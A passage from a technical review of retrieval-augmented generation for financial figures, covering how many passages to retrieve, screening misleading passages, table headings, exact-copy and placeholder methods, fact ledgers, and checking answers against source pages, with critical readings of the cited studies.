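Jin and colleagues' simplest remedy was to put the highest-ranked passages at the two ends of the list, in the order 1, 3, 5 and so on, ending with 6, 4, 2. This helped when there were many passages and made almost no difference when there were few. It probably helps less with newer models, since Li and colleagues found only small position effects in most of them.

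More recent studies differ on whether accuracy peaks at all. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports the best results at k = 3 in one scientific field and k = 5 in another. In *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), accuracy peaked at about three documents with a strong search method, but with BM25 it was still rising at five, as Jin and colleagues' results would suggest. In *AuthTrace* (2026), which searches the works of a single author, answers kept improving from k = 5 to k = 15 even though a smaller share of the passages was useful. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026), a biomedical study, found almost no change between k = 5 and k = 50, but its scores mostly measure how closely the wording matches a reference answer, so a wrong digit would barely change them.

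Sending few passages hurts accuracy most when a question needs several facts. Banerjee and colleagues tested 50 questions that each required two to four facts from different news articles. The top ten passages contained at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but every needed fact for only 19%. GPT-5 answered 60% correctly from these passages and 86% when it received every article with a needed fact plus 20 others. Even 200 passages didn't close the gap. The supplied articles were guaranteed to contain the evidence, so the difference mainly reflects failed searches.

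### A different k for each question

In *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki (2025) trained a small classifier to predict whether a question needs two, three or four passages. It was right 87.3% of the time. They then compared using the predicted number of passages with always using five, on three sets of multi-step questions.

The prediction alone did worse than the fixed k on two of the three sets. Even a perfect prediction did worse with an embedding search on MuSiQue, where 14.1% of answers were exactly correct with five passages and 12.8% with the ideal number. The search often ranked a needed passage too low, so the smaller k excluded it.

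In the version that worked, the system retrieves five passages, and the language model Mistral Nemo picks the predicted number from among them. Only those go to the model that writes the answer. Exactly correct answers, in percent, with the best of the rankings tested:

| Method | MuSiQue | MultiHop-RAG | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed k = 5 | 17.7 | 60.1 | 48.8 |
| Predicted k | 16.2 | 61.9 | 48.6 |
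| Predicted k, Mistral Nemo picks the passages | 19.9 | 62.5 | 52.9 |

A perfect choice among the five passages would have scored 21.6% on MuSiQue, so Mistral Nemo achieved a little over half of the possible gain. When Mistral Nemo also chose how many passages to keep, the score fell to 17.1%, below the score for the fixed k. The predicted number therefore helped only when combined with a careful choice of passages.

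Flan-T5-XL wrote the answers, and it is an old model whose accuracy drops easily when it is given irrelevant text. Adding a single distractor to the two passages needed for a two-step question lowered its score by more than 26%. Newer models would probably gain less from removing two or three passages. The classifier also learned from questions labeled with their number of steps, and a company's own questions don't have these labels.

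*Pre-retrieval Query Clustering for Adaptive Top-k Document Retrieval in RAG Systems* (Xia, Yamangil and Wang, 2026) describes a method that does not need those labels. It uses past questions to measure the number of retrieved documents (k) beyond which the search results stop improving, and groups questions by difficulty. The paper reports an improvement of over 36% in F1 on live traffic, and 14% fewer tokens for the easy groups without a loss of accuracy.

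### Screening for misleading passages

A system can also check for misleading passages before the model answers. In *Sieve and Sage*, Won, An and Lee (2026) use a small classifier, the Sieve, which reads the question with all the retrieved passages and estimates the probability that some are misleading. If that probability is 50% or higher, the system stops. Otherwise a larger language model, the Sage, answers the question or abstains if the evidence is insufficient.

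Won and colleagues trained the Sieve on sets of passages in which one gave a plausible but wrong answer. It also caught passages that negated the correct statement or applied it to a different subject, though neither kind was in its training data.

On 491 medical questions, the system gave 140 wrong answers, compared with 319 from DTA-chatQA, an earlier model trained to abstain. Justified abstentions rose from 108 to 289. The published rates imply that correct answers fell only from about 54 to 46, a small loss compared with the 179 wrong answers avoided. They also imply that about three in four of the answers the new system gave were wrong.

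The scoring probably exaggerates both systems' errors, and it probably exaggerates DTA-chatQA's more. When a misleading passage is present, only abstaining counts as correct. A model that ignores the passage and gives the right answer gets no credit, even though users would prefer that answer to an abstention.

When the system detects a problem, it can try to repair the set by removing each of the five passages in turn, having the Sieve check the remaining four, and sending a clean set to the Sage. On 113 general-knowledge questions where the Sieve had correctly detected a misleading passage, this raised accuracy from 24.7% to 86.7%. On 71 questions about recent news, it raised accuracy from 38.0% to 94.3%.

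These gains may not carry over to financial statements. Won and colleagues wrote their misleading passages to be false, whereas last year's statement is true and doesn't contradict this year's. The Sieve might therefore keep last year's statement when the question is only about this year. Or it might treat the two revenue figures as a conflict and remove one, leaving the model without a figure it needs to answer a question about growth. A test on real filings would need both kinds of question.

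### Why the search confuses one year with another

Choosing among the retrieved passages helps only if the right one was retrieved. *T2-RAGBench*, by Strich, Isgorur and colleagues, contains 23,088 questions about 7,318 documents from financial reports, each with text and a table. A language model reworded the questions to include details such as the company and the year, so that nearly all had only one right answer. A standard embedding search still put the right document in the top three less than 40% of the time. Given the right document, Llama 3.3 70B answered about 73% of the questions correctly.

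In *T2-RAGBench*, combining embeddings with keyword search worked best. Adding a reranker, a second model that re-scores the results, did worse than plain embedding search. The reranker was trained on ordinary web searches, which may explain why it ranked tables poorly. *Enhancing Financial Question Answering* (2026), a test on banks' financial statements, also found that reranking lowered the scores of its best search method, by 19.1% on average.

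An embedding search has trouble with figures because two passages that differ in one number get almost the same vector. Many embedding models compute a vector for each token and average them. If a passage has n tokens and a changed number affects t of them, then

change in the passage's vector ≤ (t / n) × B,

where B is the largest change in any one token's vector. In a passage of 400 tokens, replacing one token moves the average by at most 1/400 of B, whether the amount rises by a dollar or by a million.

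*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) presents this as a proof, though it isn't quite one because changing a token also alters the vectors of the tokens around it. The paper's measurements do agree with it. Patil compared 174 pairs of passages, written in the style of US government guidance, that differed in one number. On a similarity scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, the pairs averaged 0.9989 with one embedding model and 0.9979 with another. When a tax deduction rose from $22,500 to $72,500, the similarity was still 0.9998.

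The same argument applies to a year, which also takes only a few tokens. A search can rank two nearly identical vectors correctly if the small difference between them points the right way, but an unrelated change of wording elsewhere in the passage can easily outweigh that difference.

### Training the search on near misses

Shu, Liu and Xie (2026), in *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering*, trained an embedding model to better distinguish passages with these small differences. For each of 6,251 FinQA questions, a program recorded the metric, the company or division, and the period in the right passage, then looked for passages that matched on two of these and differed on the third. Of these, 38.2% had the wrong period, and 29.5% had a related but different metric, such as cost of revenue instead of revenue. The rest had the wrong company or division,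 or the wrong level, such as a division's revenue instead of the whole company's.

Training lowers the following loss for each question:

loss = −log [ e^(s/τ) / (e^(s/τ) + Σ e^(sᵢ/τ)) ]

Here s is the similarity between the question and the right passage, each sᵢ is the question's similarity to a near miss, and τ is 0.05. Suppose the right passage scores 0.80 and a single near miss scores 0.78. The fraction in brackets is then 60%, and the loss is high. If training lowers the near miss's score to 0.60, the fraction rises to 98% and the loss falls almost to zero. Random passages already score low, so training on them would change the model little.

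Shu and colleagues report that the top five results included 82.3% of the needed passages after this training, up from 72.6%. Leaving out the near misses with the wrong metric lowered that share by 4.8 points, and leaving out those with the wrong period lowered it by 3.2. The gain shows that near-identical embeddings result partly from how developers train the models, and that better training can make them more distinct.

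The size of the gain is uncertain, however. Shu and colleagues also give 82.3% as the result after three rounds of searching, with 69.7% after the first. If the first round already used the trained model, that model scored below the figure reported for the untrained one. Answer accuracy is a safer measure of the benefit. Replacing the trained search lowered the full system's accuracy on FinQA from 76.8% to 73.8% in one comparison and to 71.9% in another. The training therefore added about three to five points, on questions from the same collection that supplied the training examples.

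### Tables cut off from their headings

Sometimes a retrieved passage doesn't show what its figures mean. Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026), in *Beyond Top-K*, measured how often this happens in the 780-page annual accounts of the Indian state of Gujarat, where table rows make up 86.8% of the lines. Some tables are in lakh (100,000 rupees) and others in crore (10 million). The heading that gives the unit is typically 13 lines above the figure, and in one case 143. A passage that starts below the heading contains the figure without its unit, and a model that guesses wrongly between lakh and crore is off by a factor of 100.

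Tamang and colleagues split the report in two ways. One cut it at a fixed length. The other looked back up to 200 lines from each cut for the headings with the unit and the year, and copied them into the new passage. The table shows the percentage of passages with figures that lacked a unit or a year:

| Passage length in characters | No unit, fixed cut | No unit, headings copied | No year, fixed cut | No year, headings copied |
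|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 67.4 | 14.7 | 73.8 | 30.1 |
| 2,000 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 45.9 | 28.9 |
| 4,000 | 5.4 | 0.4 | 40.5 | 27.2 |

Copying the headings almost solves the problem with units when passages are 2,000 characters long, but it leaves more than a quarter of the passages without a year at every length. Some tables give the year once and then run on for many pages. Tamang and colleagues conclude from this that no way of splitting the report in advance could fix the missing years. That conclusion is too strong, because a program that recorded the year for each table, or looked back further than 200 lines, could probably attach the year to more of these passages.

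Adding context to passages seems to help the search. In *Enhancing Financial Question Answering*, adding context and switching to a better embedding model together raised a ranking score from 0.322 to 0.710, where 1 is perfect. The published comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two changes. Adding only the document's headings made almost no difference.

### Letting the model navigate the report

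Tamang and colleagues' own solution, READ, keeps the report whole and gives a language model tools to search the text for a word or number, list the report's headings, and read any stretch of up to 400 lines. The model might search for "Fiscal Deficit", find the row, and read upwards until it reaches the unit and the year. The search ignores commas and formatting, so a search for "48964.89" finds "48,964.89".

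They compared READ with several other methods on 51 questions, all with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every method that used split passages used the version with copied headings. "Combined search" merges embedding and keyword results and then reranks them. An answer is ungrounded if it contains a figure that appears nowhere in the text the model received. The last column gives the number of ungrounded answers among each method's failures.

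| Method | All questions correct | Single-figure lookups correct | Cost per question | Ungrounded answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| READ | 58.8% | 70.8% | $0.058 | 11 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 51.0% | 62.5% | $0.020 | 8 |
| Combined search | 29.4% | 20.8% | $0.022 | 5 |
| Agent with embedding search | 27.5% | 16.7% | $0.050 | 21 |
| Embedding search, k = 8 | 15.7% | 12.5% | $0.023 | 14 |

The embedding search did worst on lookups, which ask for one printed figure from a named row and column. It got 3 of the 24 right, and READ got 17. Over the whole test, the embedding search returned the correct page for 4.3% of questions and READ for 41.3%. READ answered more than 41.3% of questions correctly, possibly because the report prints many figures more than once.

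Repeated searching can't explain READ's advantage, because the agent limited to embedding search used the same model and could also search repeatedly. That agent usually found some relevant text, but it gave 21 ungrounded answers, the most of any method. Tamang and colleagues suggest that it kept collecting plausible passages and then drew conclusions that those passages didn't support. Some of the 21 answers may not contain invented numbers, because the check also flags figures that the model calculated from real ones, and ten of the questions require a calculation.

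READ's advantage over keyword search is less clear. READ correctly answered 13 questions that BM25 got wrong, and BM25 correctly answered 9 that READ got wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. BM25 also cost about a third as much. Two simplified versions of READ, one without the list of headings and one with a plain text search, both scored 66.7%. The test therefore supports searching this report by exact words and numbers instead of embeddings, but it doesn't show that the model itself needs to navigate the report.

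The 15.7% also understates what an embedding search can do. Raising k from 8 to 16 increased it to 35.3%, still significantly below READ. The larger k probably helped because more passages gave the model a better chance of seeing the right row along with its heading. The embedding model was small and general-purpose, and *Enhancing Financial Question Answering* suggests that a stronger one might have narrowed the gap further.

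All three researchers work for TwoSpoon, the company that paid for the study, and they wrote the questions themselves. An earlier version with 25 questions showed no significant difference between any two systems. They then added questions on wide tables and later pages, knowing these would probably be hard for methods that split the text. They disclose this, but a second test on other reports, with questions fixed in advance, would be more convincing.

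No search method can repair figures that were damaged before the search. The program that converted the Gujarat report from PDF moved some decimal points into the next row, so an interest rate of 11.00% became 1100. This error changed the size of a figure in only 0.09% of the rows with numbers, but a model that read one of those rows perfectly would still give the wrong answer.

### Shortening the passages

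A system can also compress passages instead of dropping them, either by deleting sentences that look irrelevant or by having a model summarize each passage. Deletion leaves the remaining digits intact, but it can remove a unit label such as "(Rs. in lakh)", which looks irrelevant to a question about the deficit. A summary can put the unit beside the figure, but the model has to copy every digit correctly. The summary may also leave the figure out, as the notes in Liu and Liu's filing experiment usually did.

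Retrieved passages can also omit conditions that a calculation needs. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) tested calculations based on credit card agreements. Accuracy was 75.5% with the full agreement and 72.9% with eight retrieved passages. The researchers read through the errors and found that the passages often lacked an exception or a condition from another section. Some companies would accept this small loss of accuracy for a much shorter prompt.

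There are few direct measurements of how often compression changes a digit or drops a unit. Strich and colleagues' benchmark includes two methods that could help. Both search summaries of the documents, but one gives the model the summary to answer from, while the other gives it the original document. A lower score for the first method would suggest that summarizing had lost or altered figures. It wouldn't reveal lost units, though, because the benchmark's scoring ignores factors of ten and accepts $457 billion in place of $457 million. Until someone measures those losses, it is safer to use summaries only for the search, because the model still reads the original digits and headings.

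## Inserting figures by reference or exact copy

A language model normally writes a figure token by token, so it can get the figure wrong even when the original digits are in its prompt. In several designs, the model chooses which figure to use, but software or a special copying step supplies the digits. Suppose an invented company, Alder, had revenue of $412 million in 2023 and $457 million in 2024. If the model chooses the 2024 revenue, the software inserts 457, so the number can't become 475. But if the model chooses the 2023 revenue by mistake, the software inserts 412, because it doesn't check whether the model chose the right figure.

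### Copying with a check on every token

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, built CopyGen, an add-on that controls how an existing model copies text from its prompt. After each new token, CopyGen finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the answer that also appears in the source. Once at least five tokens match, a small trained network decides whether to start copying, and a second network estimates how many tokens to copy. CopyGen then runs the proposed tokens through the model and computes a margin for each:

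margin = the model's score for the source token − its highest score for any other token.

A third network adds a correction to each margin. CopyGen keeps the proposed tokens up to the first one whose corrected margin is zero or less.

Suppose Alder's report contains the sentence "In 2024, Alder's revenue rose to $457 million", and the model starts to quote it. By the time the model has written the dollar sign, more than five tokens match the report, so copying can begin. If the model scores 475 slightly above 457, the margin for 457 might be −0.3. A correction of +0.8 would raise that margin to +0.5, so the model would write 457.

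CopyGen would probably not help if the same figure were in a table. A model answering from a table writes its own sentence, so the words before the figure usually match nothing in the source. CopyGen also doesn't check the year. If the report gives both years' revenue in sentences that begin "Alder's revenue was $", both sentences match, and the choice between 412 and 457 depends mainly on the model's own scores.

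Zhang and colleagues tested three small open-weight models on contract clauses, scientific articles, program code and long random keys. The table gives the percentage of outputs that were exactly right, averaged over the three models, with a much larger model for comparison.

| Text to copy | Small models | Small models with CopyGen | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses | 13.7 | 23.6 | 56.0 |
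| Scientific articles | 62.3 | 86.4 | 77.2 |
| Code | 76.9 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Random keys | 54.5 | 88.4 | 99.2 |
| Average | 51.9 | 70.3 | 82.5 |

The random keys are the closest to figures, because they have no meaning to help a model that has lost its place. One model changed a capital P in a key to a lowercase p, and CopyGen's correction restored it. DeepSeek copied almost all the keys perfectly without help, so its low score on contracts probably comes from misjudging where a clause ends or from errors in the required output format. Figures are also much shorter than keys. So for strong models, CopyGen would probably prevent few altered figures.

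Training the small models on the four tasks helped much more than CopyGen did, raising the average from 51.9% to 91.3%. Adding CopyGen to the trained models raised it to 95.2%. CopyGen also needs training on the kind of text it will be used on. When Zhang and colleagues left contracts out of its training, it did not improve Qwen3 8B's results on contracts. A version for financial filings would probably need training on filings.

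### A copying component inside the model

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, build copying into a model from the start of its training. They add a component that scores every earlier position in the text and turns the scores into probabilities for the tokens at those positions. If a token occurs several times, its probabilities add up. The model then combines this result with its ordinary output:

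p = (1 − λ) × p(ordinary) + λ × p(copy).

The model sets λ, the weight on copying, separately for each token, so it can lower λ when nothing in the text is worth copying. It learns when to copy from ordinary next-token prediction, without labels marking where it should.

In an invented example, suppose that λ is 0.8, that each number is a single token, and that the copying component is no better than the ordinary output at telling Alder's two years apart. The probabilities for the next token might be:

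| Next token | Ordinary output | Copying component | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 457 | 60% | 86% | 81% |
| 412 | 10% | 14% | 13% |
| Numbers not in the prompt | 30% | 0% | 6% |

Fabricated and altered numbers become much less likely, but last year's revenue becomes slightly more likely, since it too is in the prompt.

Godey and Artzi hid a seven-digit number in neutral filler of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens and asked models with 1.7 billion parameters to retrieve it. The copying component raised the average score from 14.3 to 99.4 in models whose layers each attend only to the latest 256 tokens, but only from 49.7 to 54.8 in models with full attention. The component thus helped most in models that otherwise had very poor access to the earlier text. The test doesn't show whether it helps a model choose between competing figures, which is the harder problem in financial statements.

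CopyGen works with an already trained model, while a Copy-Paste model has to be trained with its extra component. Neither design guarantees a correct figure, because both rely on learned scores.

### Placeholders that software fills

Software can guarantee that figures are copied exactly if the model never writes the digits itself. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such method, SymGen. The model receives the data as a list of named fields and writes a field's name where the value should go. For Alder, it might write `revenue was {alder.revenue_2024} million dollars`. A program then replaces the name with 457. If the model writes `alder.revenue_2023` in a sentence about 2024, the program inserts 412, which is the wrong year's figure.

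The researchers checked the references in 20 summaries of basketball games, which draw on large tables of player and team statistics. GPT-3.5 chose the right field 99.77% of the time and GPT-4 99.52% of the time. If errors are independent, a summary with 30 references has a 7% chance of at least one wrong reference at GPT-3.5's rate and a 13% chance at GPT-4's. The researchers also tried to recover the references from the finished text by searching the data for each number, but this was right only 35% to 46% of the time because the same number often appears in several fields.

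Placeholders can also make answers worse. On 32 questions about companies' finances, GPT-3.5 gave 30 acceptable answers when it wrote normally and 21 when it wrote placeholders. GPT-4's count fell from 30 to 28. Sometimes the model named a field that didn't exist, and the program printed "undefined", an error that a reader can at least see. This happened in at most 4% of outputs in the main writing tests.

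Each inserted value can link back to its field. In a study with 60 participants, people who saw these links took 20% less time to decide whether a summary was correct, but they were no better at finding the errors. The researchers had planted the errors by swapping one reference for another with a similar value.

SymGen does not stop a model from typing a number directly. In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, Solatorio (2025) addresses this with display software that marks a number as verified only if it matches a record under a stated rule. The model attaches an identifier to each number, pointing to a record with the measure, the country or company, the period, the value and the unit. In the sentence "The Philippines' economy grew by 5.7% in 2024", for example, the identifier attached to 5.7% would point to the record for the country's 2024 growth rate. A number without an identifier stays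 unmarked, even if it is correct.

A rule can allow rounding, so that "6%" passes as a rounded version of 5.7%. Solatorio's formula rounds both numbers before comparing them, which is too lenient because an answer of 6.4% would also pass. Exact matching avoids this problem but doesn't catch a figure from the wrong year. An answer of $412 million with the identifier for Alder's 2023 revenue matches the record exactly, even if the user asked about another year. To catch this error, the software would also have to compare the record's year with the year in the question.

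*Provenance Before Prose* (2026) describes a stricter system for statistical reports. A program decides which results the report may contain, their numbers and direction, and how strongly the text may state them. The model writes only the short passages that connect the results. It therefore never chooses a figure, but someone has to define in advance what belongs in the report. That is practical for a quarterly report with a fixed layout, but much less so for a system that has to answer any question.

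### Calculating in code

A placeholder can also hold a calculation. For Alder's growth, the model could write (revenue in 2024 − revenue in 2023) / revenue in 2023, and the software would return 10.9%. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested this on 200 school mathematics problems and on 200 problems with a large random number substituted into each. GPT-4 solved 95% of the ordinary problems whether or not software did the arithmetic. With the large numbers, it solved 64% by itself, 75% with calculations in placeholders and 79.5% when it wrote each solution as a program.

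*CIFQA* (2026), a system for financial questions, does all arithmetic in Python programs, including calculating interest and counting days between dates. The language model interprets the question, plans the steps and writes the answer. It could therefore still alter a digit when copying the program's result into a sentence, unless the software inserts the figure.

Code does not correct a wrong formula. If the model divides by the wrong year's revenue, Python returns the wrong growth rate without complaint.

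The need for code is sometimes exaggerated. In the FAITH study, leading models got most of the hardest calculations in the main set right. But *FinVerBench* (2026), a test of models that check financial statements, cites the study as showing that top models drop from 95.6% on simple lookups to nearly 0% on calculations with several variables.

### A ledger of figures

*Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (Agand, 2026) describes VeNRA, a system that combines stored figures and code. Before anyone asks a question, VeNRA turns the figures in company filings into a ledger, a table with one typed record per figure. The record for Alder's 2024 revenue would contain the company, the metric, the value 457, a multiplier of one million, the unit, the end of the period and the supporting words from the filing. The multiplier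 preserves the figure's scale even if the word "millions" appeared in a distant heading.

When a user asks for Alder's growth, one model identifies the company, metric and years to look for. VeNRA retrieves the matching records and some of the original text. Another model writes a Python program to compute the answer, and a third puts the result into words.

Agand tested the ledger search and the code separately on questions from three financial collections. An ungrounded answer here is a wrong answer that contains a number the evidence doesn't support.

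| Search | How the system answers | Correct | Ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | Model answers directly | 39.2% | 4.1% |
| Ledger search | Model answers directly | 37.4% | 5.3% |
| Embedding search | Model writes code | 40.4% | 1.8% |
| Ledger search | Model writes code | 49.1% | 1.2% |

The percentages are consistent with 171 questions, so the full system answered 17 more correctly than the ordinary one. Ungrounded answers fell from seven to two, but that drop is weak evidence of an improvement. Even if five answers became grounded and none became ungrounded, chance would make all five changes go the same way 6.25% of the time.

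About half of the answers were still wrong, although Agand describes the 1.2% as near-zero hallucination. In 40 cases, the search missed the evidence. In another 13, the system confused similar items, such as operating income and income from operations. The ordinary system made 10 such errors, so the ledger and the code did not reduce them. Only 68.8% of the full system's programs ran at the first attempt.

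In the second row of the table, the ledger search found the right evidence for 34 more questions than the embedding search did, but the model also gave 35 more badly formed answers. The ledger search's prompts averaged 1,236 tokens instead of 680, and Agand attributes the extra badly formed answers to the dense mixture of tables, records and text. Another possible explanation is that many of the 34 questions were hard to answer even with the evidence, so errors previously counted as search failures now counted as badly formed answers. A fairer test would give the model the same evidence with and without the additional records.

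### Errors made while building the ledger

A wrong record in the ledger affects every answer that uses it. If a program that reads Alder's table swaps the two year headings, VeNRA will store 412 as the 2024 revenue and 457 as the 2023 revenue. Python will then calculate a fall of 9.8% instead of growth of 10.9%, even though both numbers were copied exactly from the filing.

VeNRA reads tables with ordinary software and uses a language model only for facts in prose, some of which are easy to misread. For example, a loan's interest rate may be "SOFR plus 2.25%". SOFR is a benchmark rate that changes daily, so storing 2.25% as the loan's rate would be wrong. VeNRA labels the rate as a formula and leaves its value empty so that later calculations don't use 2.25% as the full rate. It also labels limits, such as a maximum level of debt, so that they aren't mistaken for actual results.

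The extraction model has to supply a quotation for each fact it takes from prose, and software looks for the quotation in the source. If the exact words aren't there, a match on the number alone can be enough. A second check requires at least 30% of the important words in the metric's name to appear in the passage. The checks rejected 754 of the 2,541 proposed facts (29.7%). This rate doesn't measure how many of the 1,787 accepted facts were wrong, or how many of the rejected ones were right.

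It is also unclear whether the checks would catch a wrong year. As the method is described, they cover only the quotation and the metric's name, so a record that gives Alder's 2024 revenue as $412 million could pass both if the passage contains "revenue" and "412", even if the year is wrong. But in reporting the results, Agand writes that the second check also confirms the company and the period. One wrong answer in the test came from a bad match in the ledger, where the model used a figure from a similar company.

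As a safeguard, the model that writes the code compares the ledger records with the original text and can use the figure from the text if they disagree. This may correct some answers, but it has the model copying digits into the program itself again.

Agand also trained a small detector to catch errors that get through. A program made the training examples by adding errors common in financial systems to correct answers. It replaced a table value with a neighbouring one (from the wrong year or line), put a wrong number into a calculation, changed the year in the question, or swapped "millions" and "billions". In 93.0% of 228 test pairs, the detector accepted the correct answer and rejected the altered one. It caught 83.6% of naturally occurring errors and wrongly rejected 18.5% of correct answers. It was no better than Gemini 2.5 Flash at detecting neighbouring-value errors, though the comparison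 had only about 13 such pairs.

### Statistical tables in a long prompt

Google's DataGemma project shows how often a model misquotes figures when no software controls the copying. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024) connected language models to Data Commons, a collection of more than 250 billion public statistics. In one version, a Gemma 2 model turned the user's question into requests for data, and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the resulting tables in its prompt. These prompts averaged 38,000 tokens across a set of synthetic questions and reached 348,000.

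The researchers tried Gemma 2 models of two sizes for making the requests. Gemini's quoted figures matched the tables in 98.6% of 210 cases with the smaller model and 98.9% of 190 cases with the larger, which leaves about five mismatches in 400. This result and Liu's finding that random numbers barely affected the recall of a four-digit code both suggest that the presence of many numbers is not enough to cause misquotation.

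The evidence is not conclusive, because the study did not test shorter tables for comparison, and Gemini used the tables for only 24 or 29 of the 101 test questions. The prompts for those questions may have been shorter than average. Gemini could also choose which figures to quote, and members of the research team did most of the checking. They compared each figure with the retrieved table, which doesn't show whether the table held the statistic the user wanted.

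In another version of DataGemma, the model wrote its own figure along with a request for the official one, and software displayed the two side by side. The lookup returned the right statistic for the question only about 58% of the time. When it failed, the database had usually returned a related statistic, often because it lacked the right one, and sometimes the model's request didn't fit the question. The official figures were still right far more often than the model's own, which were right 5% of the time with the smaller model and 17% with the larger.

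With the tables in its prompt, Gemini made far more errors in its conclusions than in its quotations. About 52 of its 205 inferences across two runs were faulty, with accuracy of 71.9% in one run and 76.4% in the other. Some were false, such as a list of the top five countries that left one out. Others went beyond the data, such as the conclusion that a median age of 35 meant a large population of young professionals and families. Code could have sorted the countries correctly, but exact copying would have fixed only the five or so misquoted figures.

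## Checking each figure against its source page

A model can answer a question about this year's revenue by copying last year's figure exactly. After the model has answered, a separate program can look for such errors by comparing each number with the source. The simplest test is whether the number appears there at all. This test is much less reliable when the program searches a long document, which contains so many numbers that a wrong one can easily match one of them.

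### A check on 1,617 answers

Tesseract Academy's *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (2026) tested this kind of check on FinanceBench, Patronus AI's 2023 set of questions about company filings. The release includes 2,400 answers from 16 model configurations, each run on 150 questions. Some configurations had no documents, some received the right evidence, and others had to search for it. People had already marked 1,135 answers correct, 528 incorrect and 737 as refusals, so Tesseract Academy could test a checking program without running a model.

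The test used the 1,617 answers that gave a figure, of which 1,112 (68.8%) were correct and 505 wrong. FinanceBench also records the page that holds the evidence for each question. The main check flagged an answer if its figure did not appear on that page. The published rates correspond to these counts:

| Reason for flagging an answer | Flagged | Wrong among those | Share of all wrong answers caught | Accuracy of the rest |
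|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure not on the evidence page | 638 | 290 | 57.4% | 78.0% |
| Figure nowhere in the filing | 66 | 18 | 3.6% | 68.6% |
| Figure not on the page, and simple arithmetic can't produce it | 9 | 2 | 0.4% | 68.7% |
| Answer contains a sum that doesn't work out | 22 | 20 | 4.0% | 69.6% |

The page check left 979 answers (60.5%), of which 764 were correct. Withholding 638 answers at random would have stopped about 199 wrong ones, so the check clearly did better than chance, but 215 wrong answers still got through.

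Searching the whole filing for each figure did not help identify wrong answers. The 66 answers it flagged were wrong slightly less often than average, so withholding them slightly raised the error rate among the rest.

### Numbers that match by accident

The median evidence page contains 69 distinct numbers and the median filing 1,270, about 18 times as many. Tesseract Academy concludes that a wrong figure nearly always matches something in the filing by coincidence. Coincidence is probably only part of the explanation, because a model that gives last year's revenue, or another division's, may have taken it from the filing. The study does not separate coincidental matches from figures taken from the wrong place in the filing, and the whole-filing check misses both kinds of error.

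In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) separated invented numbers from misattributed ones. They labelled 256 numerical claims in papers by AI research agents, which run experiments and write up the results. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run. A program that only checked whether a number appeared in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed figures.

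Their own program also scores how well the words around a number identify a particular result. It then compares the number's match with the matches for decoys, which are nearby values. If 455 and 459 fit the files as well as 457 does, the match for 457 is weak evidence. The program confirmed 85 of the labelled claims, and people could trace 78 of them to the right source.

But it confirmed only 23% of the claims it evaluated, and people could trace most of the others to their sources. So an unconfirmed number is a reason to check again, not evidence of an error. A language model given the same evidence confirmed more of the sound claims, but it also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

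### Why arithmetic excuses almost everything

Many correct answers to financial questions are calculated, so the figure doesn't appear on any page. Tesseract Academy tried also accepting figures that arithmetic on the page's numbers could produce, but this cleared 629 of the 638 flagged answers, including 288 of the 290 wrong ones.

A program can check a percentage by looking for two numbers on the source page that produce it when added, subtracted, multiplied or divided. A page with 69 numbers has 2,346 pairs, which give up to 11,730 results. There are only about 1,000 percentages between 0 and 100 with one decimal place, so some pair will produce almost any percentage a model might invent.

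The excuse fails because it covers nearly every flagged answer. Tesseract Academy also calls it "anti-informative", because 45.8% of the excused answers were wrong, compared with 22.2% of those not excused. But the 22.2% is two answers out of nine, too few to show that excused answers are more likely to be wrong. If the nine had the same error rate as all the flagged answers, two or fewer would be wrong about 14% of the time.

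Checking a sum that the model has written out is much safer, because the answer shows which calculation to check. Of the 22 answers with an incorrect sum, 20 were wrong. Such errors are rare, though, so this check catches few of the wrong answers.

### The cost of withheld answers

The page check also flagged 348 correct answers, nearly a third of all the correct ones. Calculated figures explain many of these. In 51 of the 150 questions the reference answer is a number, and in 32 of those the number doesn't appear in the evidence, usually because it is a calculated figure such as a ratio or an average over several years. The check would flag even a correct answer to those 32, which makes its higher recall on the 51 questions, 72.5%, less impressive.

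Whether to withhold flagged answers depends on how much harm a wrong figure would do. Here the check withheld 1.2 correct answers for every wrong one, which may be acceptable for an investment report. That ratio rises as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time and the check flags the same shares of correct and wrong answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the check would withhold 29 of the 50 wrong ones and 297 of the 950 correct ones, or about ten correct answers for each wrong one.

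The results for individual configurations fit this pattern. The share of flagged answers that were wrong was 93% in a configuration where 78% of all answers were wrong, but 21% in one where 11% were wrong. Today's models make fewer errors than those of 2023, so a flag would more often be a false alarm. It would then make more sense to show the flagged figure with a warning, or send it to a person, than to hide it.

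### The page a working system would check

The 57.4% also depends on information that a company would not have. The program had no access to the correct answer, but it used FinanceBench's annotations to identify the page containing the evidence. A deployed system has only the pages it retrieved or the page the model cites. Tesseract Academy recommends checking against the retrieved passage and promises a nine-point gain in accuracy, but it measured that gain with the annotated page.

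The choice between checking against the annotated page and checking against the retrieved text matters most when the search fails. Suppose a user asks for Alder's revenue in 2024 and the search returns only the 2023 report. The model answers $412 million, the 2023 figure, and the program passes it because 412 appears in the retrieved text. A check against the annotated page, which would come from the 2024 report, would catch the error unless that report also prints the 2023 figure for comparison. In the Treasury test, most of the lost accuracy came from searches of this kind, so a check against retrieved text would miss many important errors.

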